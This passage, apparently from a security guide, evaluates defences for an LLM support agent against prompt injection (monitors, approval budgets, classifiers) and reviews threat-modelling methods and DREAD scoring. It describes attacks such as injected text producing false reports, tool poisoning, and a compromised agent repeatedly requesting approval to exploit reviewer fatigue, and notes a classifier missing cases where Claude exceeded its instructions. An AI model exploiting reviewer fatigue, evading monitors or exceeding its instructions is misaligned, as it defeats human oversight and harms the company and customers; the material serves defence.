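*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* simulates the worst case, in which an attacker controls the model completely, tries every variation of every attack in a library, and keeps asking the human reviewer for approval. Severe actions, such as changing a system's configuration or leaking confidential data, are those that score at least 8 out of 10 for harm.

| Defence | Runs with any unauthorised action | Runs with a severe action |
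|---|---|---|
| Warnings in the prompt, spotlighting or a detector | 100% | 100% |
| Human approval without a monitor | 100% | 100% |
| List of tools | 92% | 62% |
| Careful argument checks | 62% | 8% |
| Task-bound monitor | 23% | 0% |

The first row follows from the assumption that the attacker controls the model, so it doesn't measure how good any detector is. The zero also partly results from the test's design, because the monitor's permissions matched the standard the researchers used to judge each action. A real company's rules will have gaps. When the researchers randomly removed a fifth of the monitor's rules, average harm rose from 0.69 to 1.62 on the 10-point scale. With two-fifths removed, it reached 3.21.

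Adding a detector to the monitor made ordinary attacks succeed less often but didn't help in the worst case. A company can use a detector to reduce the number of attacks its monitor has to handle, but having one isn't a reason to relax the monitor's rules.

### Harm within permitted actions

In the tests with real models, every attack that got past the task-bound monitor occurred in the same task. The agent had permission to write a status report, and the injected text made it write a false one. The monitor could check where the report went but not whether it was true. Fourteen of 312 attacks on the two models succeeded this way.

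The refund promise to the stranger is a similar case, as is a reply with a link to a fake login page, if the agent may include links. The simulation rates a false report 3 out of 10 because it scores the tool rather than the content. A company whose agent gives customers wrong safety advice might reasonably rate a false report much higher.

Checks on where a value came from can also fail when the approved source contains false information. Li and colleagues found that ToolFence wrongly accepted five of 285 unauthorised calls, all from one task. The attacker had tricked the user into giving the attacker's account as a new landlord's, so the account number did come from the user's request. An agent that pays invoices would have the same weakness if its rules accepted any account number printed on an invoice. An attacker would only need to send a convincing invoice, as in the October phishing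 campaign. The company could instead require the account to match its supplier records, and have staff confirm any change by phone.

Limiting how many actions an agent can take helps when rules can't be used to assess their content. For example, the support agent might be limited to one reply per incoming email, sent only to the original sender, and barred from offering a refund without a matching entry in Salesforce. A malicious email could then trigger at most one misleading reply.

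### Approval and approval fatigue

A person can judge whether a refund promise is justified, which a fixed rule often can't. In the simulation, with the task-bound monitor already in place, requiring a reviewer's approval for even minor actions after the agent had read untrusted text cut average harm from 0.69 to 0.26. This led to an average of 0.57 approval requests per honest task. Requiring approval only for severe actions didn't reduce harm, because the monitor already blocked them.

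These gains assume that a fresh reviewer catches 90 percent of bad requests, which is optimistic. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a much lower figure from an experiment with the company's coding agent. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

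The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than an employee would. But ordinary users show a similar habit. Claude Code's users approve 97 percent of requests to run a command, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with approval switched off. Yet users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents. Some of those rejections are surely about quality rather than safety, but the difference suggests that people pay more attention to one meaningful decision than to dozens of small ones.

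A compromised agent can exploit a reviewer's fatigue by asking repeatedly. Even a reviewer who catches 90 percent of bad requests has only a 35 percent chance of refusing ten in a row, if the requests are independent. The simulation addresses this with an approval budget, which automatically refuses further requests in a task after a fixed number. With no monitor, a budget of one request reduced the share of runs with severe actions from 100 to 17 percent, but a budget of eight barely helped.

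These results suggest that the support agent's approval requests should be few and informative. The monitor could let routine replies through and ask for approval only when a reply would contain restricted data, go to a new address or promise money. Microsoft recommends showing where untrusted data came from and which new recipients would get information. McKerchar suggests either a unique code for each request, so that the agent can't reuse an old approval, or a passkey that the employee confirms with a fingerprint or similar check.

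Anthropic has replaced many approval requests with a classifier, a language model that judges each action. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the tool results, so hostile text in an email can't reach it directly. The classifier blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions, the classifier missed 17 percent. In the cases it missed, it often identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action.

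Anthropic was testing its own product, and both tests covered coding rather than customer mail. The classifier may well be better than a tired reviewer, but because it is a model, it can't set a firm limit the way a fixed rule can. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Who has adopted these designs

In May 2026, McKerchar wrote that no mainstream harness had adopted CaMeL or the Dual LLM pattern, and named Claude Code, Cursor, Hermes, GitHub Copilot Agent and Gemini CLI. GitHub is now a partial exception, because its command-line agent, Copilot CLI, has experimental data tracking that users can switch on. The feature covers only selected tools from GitHub's own MCP server, so it wouldn't protect an agent that also reads Gmail and Salesforce.

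Microsoft released FIDES on 20 May as an experimental option in Agent Framework, its library for building agents, so a company that builds its own support agent can use data tracking without developing the technique itself. Claude Code's automatic mode relies on a classifier instead. McKerchar's broader point that companies can't expect this protection by default still applies to these products.

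Developers give several reasons for caution:

- **Setup:** to add a new server to Microsoft's experimental gateway, a developer has to describe each tool's output, write a function that passes on its labels, and write or choose a policy for it.
- **Upkeep:** Willison worries about any design that expects users to write and maintain security policies, and admits to finding such policies hard after two decades of work on application security.
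- **Quality:** if FIDES hides untrusted text from the main model, the agent works from summaries and pays for a second model call.
- **Flexibility:** McKerchar notes that an agent restricted to predefined tools can't improvise or explore a new service, and that companies have abandoned trials of agents too constrained to be useful.

The effort is easier to justify for some agents than for others. Microsoft considers ordinary tool calls enough when all the data comes from one trusted source and the worst outcome is a wrong answer. The support agent reads strangers' mail and can write to anyone, so it is a strong candidate for tracking. McKerchar advises companies to start with their three to five most sensitive connections and give the agent only fixed operations there. For the support agent, a tool that replies only to the sender of an existing email would be a sensible first choice, because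 it prevents an attacker from choosing the recipient without affecting legitimate replies.

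## How well do these threat models work in practice?

A company can choose controls only for threats its team has identified, so it matters which threats a threat-modelling method misses. Researchers have measured this by comparing a method's output with a published list of risks, with flaws deliberately put into a system, or with the work of human experts. A method can do well on one comparison and badly on another.

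### Three methods and one firm's email system

Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues used a published list. They worked with the small firm whose system turns customers' emails into market reports. A literature search in June 2025 returned 337 papers. Eight were suitable, and the researchers chose three methods from them, all published in 2024:

- **AIaaS** groups the system's assets into data, model, environment and process, and gives a STRIDE-based list of threats for each.
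- **ADMIn** starts from known attacks on datasets, models and inputs.
- **ThreatFinderAI** is a software tool that adds AI assets such as prompts to the diagram and draws threats from catalogues including MITRE ATLAS.

The researchers applied each method to the four processes that use generative AI and to the data flowing in and out of them. They then matched the results to OWASP's 2025 list of risks for LLM applications.

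| OWASP category | AIaaS | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Missed | Found | Found |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Found | Found | Found |
| Data and model poisoning | Found | Found | Found |
| Unbounded consumption | Found | Found | Found |
| Supply chain vulnerabilities | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Excessive agency | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Improper output handling | Missed | Missed | Missed |
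| System prompt leakage | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Misinformation | Missed | Missed | Missed |

The tenth category, weaknesses in vectors and embeddings, didn't apply to this system, so the two better methods covered four of the nine applicable categories and AIaaS covered three.

Two of the gaps are serious for an agent connected to SaaS applications: supply chain vulnerabilities, such as a hostile MCP server, and excessive agency, such as a token that allows far more than the task needs. One likely reason for the gaps is that the methods draw on research into attacks on models, such as poisoning their training data. They cover less of what a working model can do with other people's systems. A team that uses one of these methods should add its own entries for the suppliers of its connectors and for what each token is allowed to do.

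Seven members of the firm's development team then rated the methods on a six-point scale. ThreatFinderAI got the highest average on all seven measures, including the effort of regular use. All three methods got their lowest ratings for finding threats that involve human behaviour. One member called prompt injection "a real eye-opener" and said the team on its own would not have noticed the risk of leaks through cloud services.

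The study covers a single system. The raters read a report of the results without applying the methods, so their effort ratings are only expectations. The researchers decided which threats matched which category and left out unclear matches, so some methods may have received too little credit. Nobody established that the firm's system had a flaw in each category, so a method that "missed" a category did not necessarily overlook a flaw.

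### Scoring threats with DREAD

A team that has listed its threats must decide which to fix first. Huang and colleagues ranked their 57 MCP threats with DREAD, a method in which a rater gives each threat up to 10 points on each of five factors and adds them up. They call a total of 40 or more critical, 25 to 39 high, 11 to 24 medium, and anything below 11 low. University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Microsoft DREAD Threat Classification* (2026) traces the method to Jason Taylor of Microsoft's Internet Explorer team and a book published in 2003.

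| Factor | What earns more points | Prompt injection | Tool poisoning | Advanced tool poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage | Greater harm | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Reproducibility | An attack that is easier to repeat | 10 | 7.5 | 5 |
| Exploitability | Less skill or equipment needed | 10 | 9 | 2.5 |
| Affected users | More people harmed | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| Discoverability | A weakness that is easier to find | 10 | 10 | 0 |
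| Total | | 50 (critical) | 46.5 (critical) | 21.5 (medium) |

Advanced tool poisoning uses specially built inputs and manipulated context to change how the model interprets and uses tools. It is roughly a more sophisticated version of basic tool poisoning, yet its score is less than half as high.

Discoverability accounts for 10 points of the 25-point gap between them, and exploitability for 6.5. The lower mark for exploitability makes sense, because fewer attackers have the skill. The lower marks for damage and affected users are harder to justify, because an attacker who succeeds by either route can misuse the same tools against the same people.

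Other scores fit poorly with what has happened to real companies. Exposure of a configuration file containing API keys gets 10 points, the lowest total on the list, with zero for both damage and affected users. Theft of a client's credentials gets 38.5, although an exposed configuration file is one way to steal them. "Cross-repository data theft", which resembles the support agent's leak of private code, gets only 18.5. These low scores are partly due to DREAD's damage scale, which gives 5 points for disclosing information and 10 for destroying data or making a system unavailable. The scale fits the support agent poorly because the agent's worst outcomes are leaks, though it may suit a company that mainly fears outages.

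Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring is subjective. Their tables also contain small errors. The factors for SQL injection add up to 32.5, but the printed total is 30. A threat with 39.5 points is labelled "critical", although that band starts at 40. Neither error changes the ranking much, but a team that copies such scores into its own model should check the sums and redo the judgements.

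The scores also don't support one of the paper's main conclusions, that the most severe weaknesses are on the client side. Of the eight threats rated critical, six belong to the MCP server, one to the model and one to the data stores. The highest score in the host and client tables is 39. The paper's test of seven clients showed that tool poisoning does take effect through the client, but a reader who sorted the threats by component and score would address the server first.

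### Should a threat score lower for being hard to find?

The rater gave advanced tool poisoning no DREAD points for discoverability because they judged it hard to discover. Scoring this way is defensible because a team with time for one repair can reasonably start with a weakness that any attacker would easily notice. eSecurity Planet's *Which Threat Risk Model Is Right for Your Organization?* quotes LeBlanc, who co-wrote the 2003 book and defended DREAD on the ground that its five factors are independent.

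But a flaw's discoverability score can change quickly. Shostack + Friends' *The DREAD Pirates* points out that a flaw may deserve a 1 on Monday and a 10 on Tuesday, after somebody publishes it, so its rank rises even though it can do no more harm than before. Teams also tend to underestimate how easily others will find flaws in their product. According to the same post, Microsoft adopted a "bug bar", which sets out in advance how severe each kind of flaw is, because DREAD scores conflicted with the urgency of flaws reported from outside.

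The discoverability factor fits tool poisoning especially badly. An attacker who writes a hostile tool description creates the weakness, so they don't have to discover one in the company's system. The technique has been public since April 2025. A poisoned description that is hard to find mostly harms the company, whose staff may overlook it for months, so difficulty of discovery is a reason to give the threat more attention.

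Some assessors avoid the problem by giving every threat in an existing application the top score for discoverability. Advanced tool poisoning would then score 31.5 points and move from medium to high. Because every threat gets the same 10 points, discoverability no longer affects the order, so a team could leave it out and rank threats on the other four factors.

Raters would still disagree. Shostack + Friends considers inconsistency DREAD's worst fault, because nothing settles whether a flaw deserves a 6 or a 7, yet at a company that fixes everything above 6.5, that choice determines whether the flaw gets fixed. The score also doesn't account for how much work the repair takes. Removing an unused scope may take five minutes, so the support agent's team should do it at once, whatever the threat's score.

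### Whether diagrams help reviewers

Threat modellers spend much of their time on diagrams, but there is little evidence about how much this helps. In *Assessing the usefulness of Data Flow Diagrams for validating security threats*, Mbaka, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked 98 students in two countries to separate real threats to a system from invented ones. Students who had a sequence diagram, which shows the order in which parts of a system exchange messages, considered a data-flow diagram a useful addition, but it had no significant effect on how well they did the task.

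Data-flow diagrams may still be useful despite the experiment's result, because the students already had another diagram, which may have told them much of what they needed. They also checked a finished list of threats, whereas a team drawing a new system uses the diagram to find them. Experienced engineers might get more from the diagrams. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024) proposes an experiment with practitioners that would compare reviewers who have no extra material, advice from a language model, or both the advice and a diagram. Its pilot involved 41 master's students.

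Like the students, a company's reviewers may find the diagram helpful without checking the threats any better. A team can test this with the researchers' method by adding a few invented threats to the support agent's list, such as a leak through a provider that isn't connected, and seeing whether reviewers reject them.

The result also suggests labelling the diagram with information that no other document contains. For the support agent, this includes who can write to each flow and when each copy is deleted. The experiment did not test a diagram with such labels.

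### Threat models written by AI

*ThreatForest* (2026) cites industry surveys in which organisations either skip threat modelling or reserve it for their most critical systems. Automation could extend it to the systems they leave out. ThreatForest turns a code repository into attack trees, diagrams that break an attacker's goal into the steps that lead to it. *ASTRIDE* (2025) works from pictures of an agent's architecture and adds a seventh category to STRIDE for attacks specific to AI agents. That category groups prompt injection, unsafe tool calls and subverted reasoning, so a team would still need to separate them before choosing controls.

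In *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) tested one such tool, ThreMoLIA, on two applications with deliberate flaws. They built ThreMoLIA themselves, and it used OpenAI's GPT-5. They compared it with Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool, which follows STRIDE. Both tools received only diagrams and descriptions at first, and ThreMoLIA later received more documentation for the second application. An expert then judged which of the known flaws each tool's listed threats covered.

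| Application | Known flaws | ThreMoLIA, first run | ThreMoLIA, best result | Microsoft's tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AzureGoat, a cloud application | 7 | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| VulnBank, a banking application | 63 | 46 | 58 | 35 |
| Total | 70 | 53 | 65 | 39 |

Ten of VulnBank's flaws were in its AI customer support, the part most like the support agent. Microsoft's tool found none of them, and ThreMoLIA's best configurations found all ten. Of the other 53 flaws, ThreMoLIA found 48 and Microsoft's tool found 35.

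ThreMoLIA's best result for VulnBank combined the output of two configurations, which separately found 54 and 52 flaws. A company can easily do the same by running a tool more than once and merging the lists. But the score measures only how many known flaws a tool covers and does not penalise irrelevant threats. A tool could score very well by listing every flaw in the textbooks, which would leave staff to sort through them. Both applications may also have been in GPT-5's training data, and the researchers renamed them to reduce that risk.

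LLM-based tools look less effective when their threat models are compared with those of human experts. *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) evaluated 56 threat models that six tools produced for two systems using biometric login. The output somewhat resembled the work of human threat modellers, but the tools performed poorly overall, especially at finding the threats that experts had found. Software matched the tools' threats to the experts' by comparing the meaning of sentences, so it may have missed some that the tools described differently.

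These two results are compatible. Applications built for practice tend to contain well-known kinds of flaws, which appear often in a language model's training data. Experts also notice dangers that depend on how a particular system works, such as a Salesforce setting that emails customers whenever their case changes. An AI tool is therefore useful for catching common omissions, but it is a poor substitute for someone who knows the company's systems.

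Small models are a riskier choice. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, 2026) tested eight relatively small open models, in 52 configurations, on sorting six threats to 5G phone networks into the STRIDE categories. The larger ones generally did better, but not consistently or well enough to rely on. Extra training on security or telecommunications texts didn't consistently help. Some answers contained invented categories or explanations that contradicted the label. Six threats are too few to rank the models precisely, and the study didn't include the strongest models available.

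Such faults can be hard to notice in a fluent answer. Shostack + Friends' *Claude Opus 4.7 and Threat Modeling* examines a threat model that Claude wrote for a short piece of code. The threat model identified real problems, including passwords in the code and SQL injection, but its list of "assets at risk" mixed things worth stealing with methods of attack and their results, which made it hard to act on. The post calls the answer just credible enough to convince a non-expert. It covers only one answer to one simple prompt, from a model that newer ones have overtaken, and its author sells training in threat modelling. Still, it sensibly advises developers to know enough about the subject to notice when an answer is odd.

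The support agent's team could ask an AI to list threats in the six-field format. An entry that omits the authority used or the affected provider is probably too vague to keep. A person should then check each remaining entry against the actual tokens and settings.

### When to review the model again

A threat model describes the system as it was when the team wrote it. OpenAI says the document should record clear triggers for a new review, including new tools, data access, autonomy and execution environments. New scopes should also trigger a review, because they widen what the agent, or anyone who steals its credentials, can do.

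| Change | Example for the support agent | What the team reopens |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | An update lets the Slack connector share files outside the company | Every path that could end at the new exit |
| Scopes | The GitHub token gains permission to manage webhooks | The provider record and the entries for a stolen token |
| Data | Finance starts keeping price plans in a repository the agent can read | Sensitivity labels and permitted readers |
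| Model | The vendor replaces the language model | Injection test results and the wording of instructions |
| Autonomy | The agent starts answering mail without an employee's request | Every entry that relies on a person noticing something |
| Execution environment | The harness moves to a vendor's servers | Where credentials and copies of data are kept |

A change of model isn't on OpenAI's list, but it should prompt a review because a newer model can be easier to attack, as Mistral Large 3 was in Shaikh and Montaruli's tests. The company should find out whether its vendor announces such changes.

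Reviewing the whole document after each change would take too long, and staff would soon stop doing it. OpenAI notes that threat modelling is easier to apply to separate components than to a broad system. The team can review the changed component first, then how it combines with other components.

The developers in the study by Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues said they would need clear ownership, templates and a link to their task tracker. For the support agent, a request for a new scope could open a review task automatically, and an administrator would grant the scope only after the person responsible for that provider had closed the task. Changes at a provider don't go through the company's task tracker, so the team also needs a fixed date to compare the records with the live settings.

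### What an incident or a test should change

Suppose the team sends the support agent a test email that asks it to publish private code. The agent finds the code and proposes a public comment, but the monitor blocks it. OpenAI distinguishes a blocked attempt from a completed effect, and this test contains both, because the agent still reads the code, and copies go to the model provider and the trace log. The entry should record that the control on comments worked and the control on reading failed.

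After a real incident, the team could update the document in five steps:

1. **Find the entry that describes what happened.** If there is none, write one.
2. **Find out why the model was wrong.** The diagram may have left out a flow, the checklist may have lacked a category, or the team may have relied on an assumption such as "nothing can leave through Slack".
3. **Stop counting the failed control.** The effective blast radius stays larger until a test shows that the repair works.
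4. **Keep the attack as a test.** The team runs it again after every relevant change.
5. **Look for the same mistake elsewhere.** Other agents may use the same connector or rest on the same assumption.

The second step matters most for future threats. A Drift customer that only added "stolen Salesforce token" to its list of threats after August 2025 would still have been unprepared for the theft of email tokens from the same vendor. Correcting the assumption that a vendor's token store is safe would have covered both kinds of theft.

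When an agent passes a test, the team should record the date, the model version and the attacks tried, but leave the threat in the document. General benchmarks leave out many kinds of attack. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and Bray, 2026) sorted attacks from 932 studies into a STRIDE-based grid of four targets and six techniques. The three main benchmarks, including AgentDojo, covered at most a quarter of the grid combined.

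No standard benchmark tested attacks that disrupt a service, although published attacks have made models process 46 times as much text as normal. A vendor's good AgentDojo score therefore doesn't measure whether a stranger could use up the support agent's monthly budget with a few emails. To find out, the company would have to send such emails itself and check that a spending limit stops the agent.
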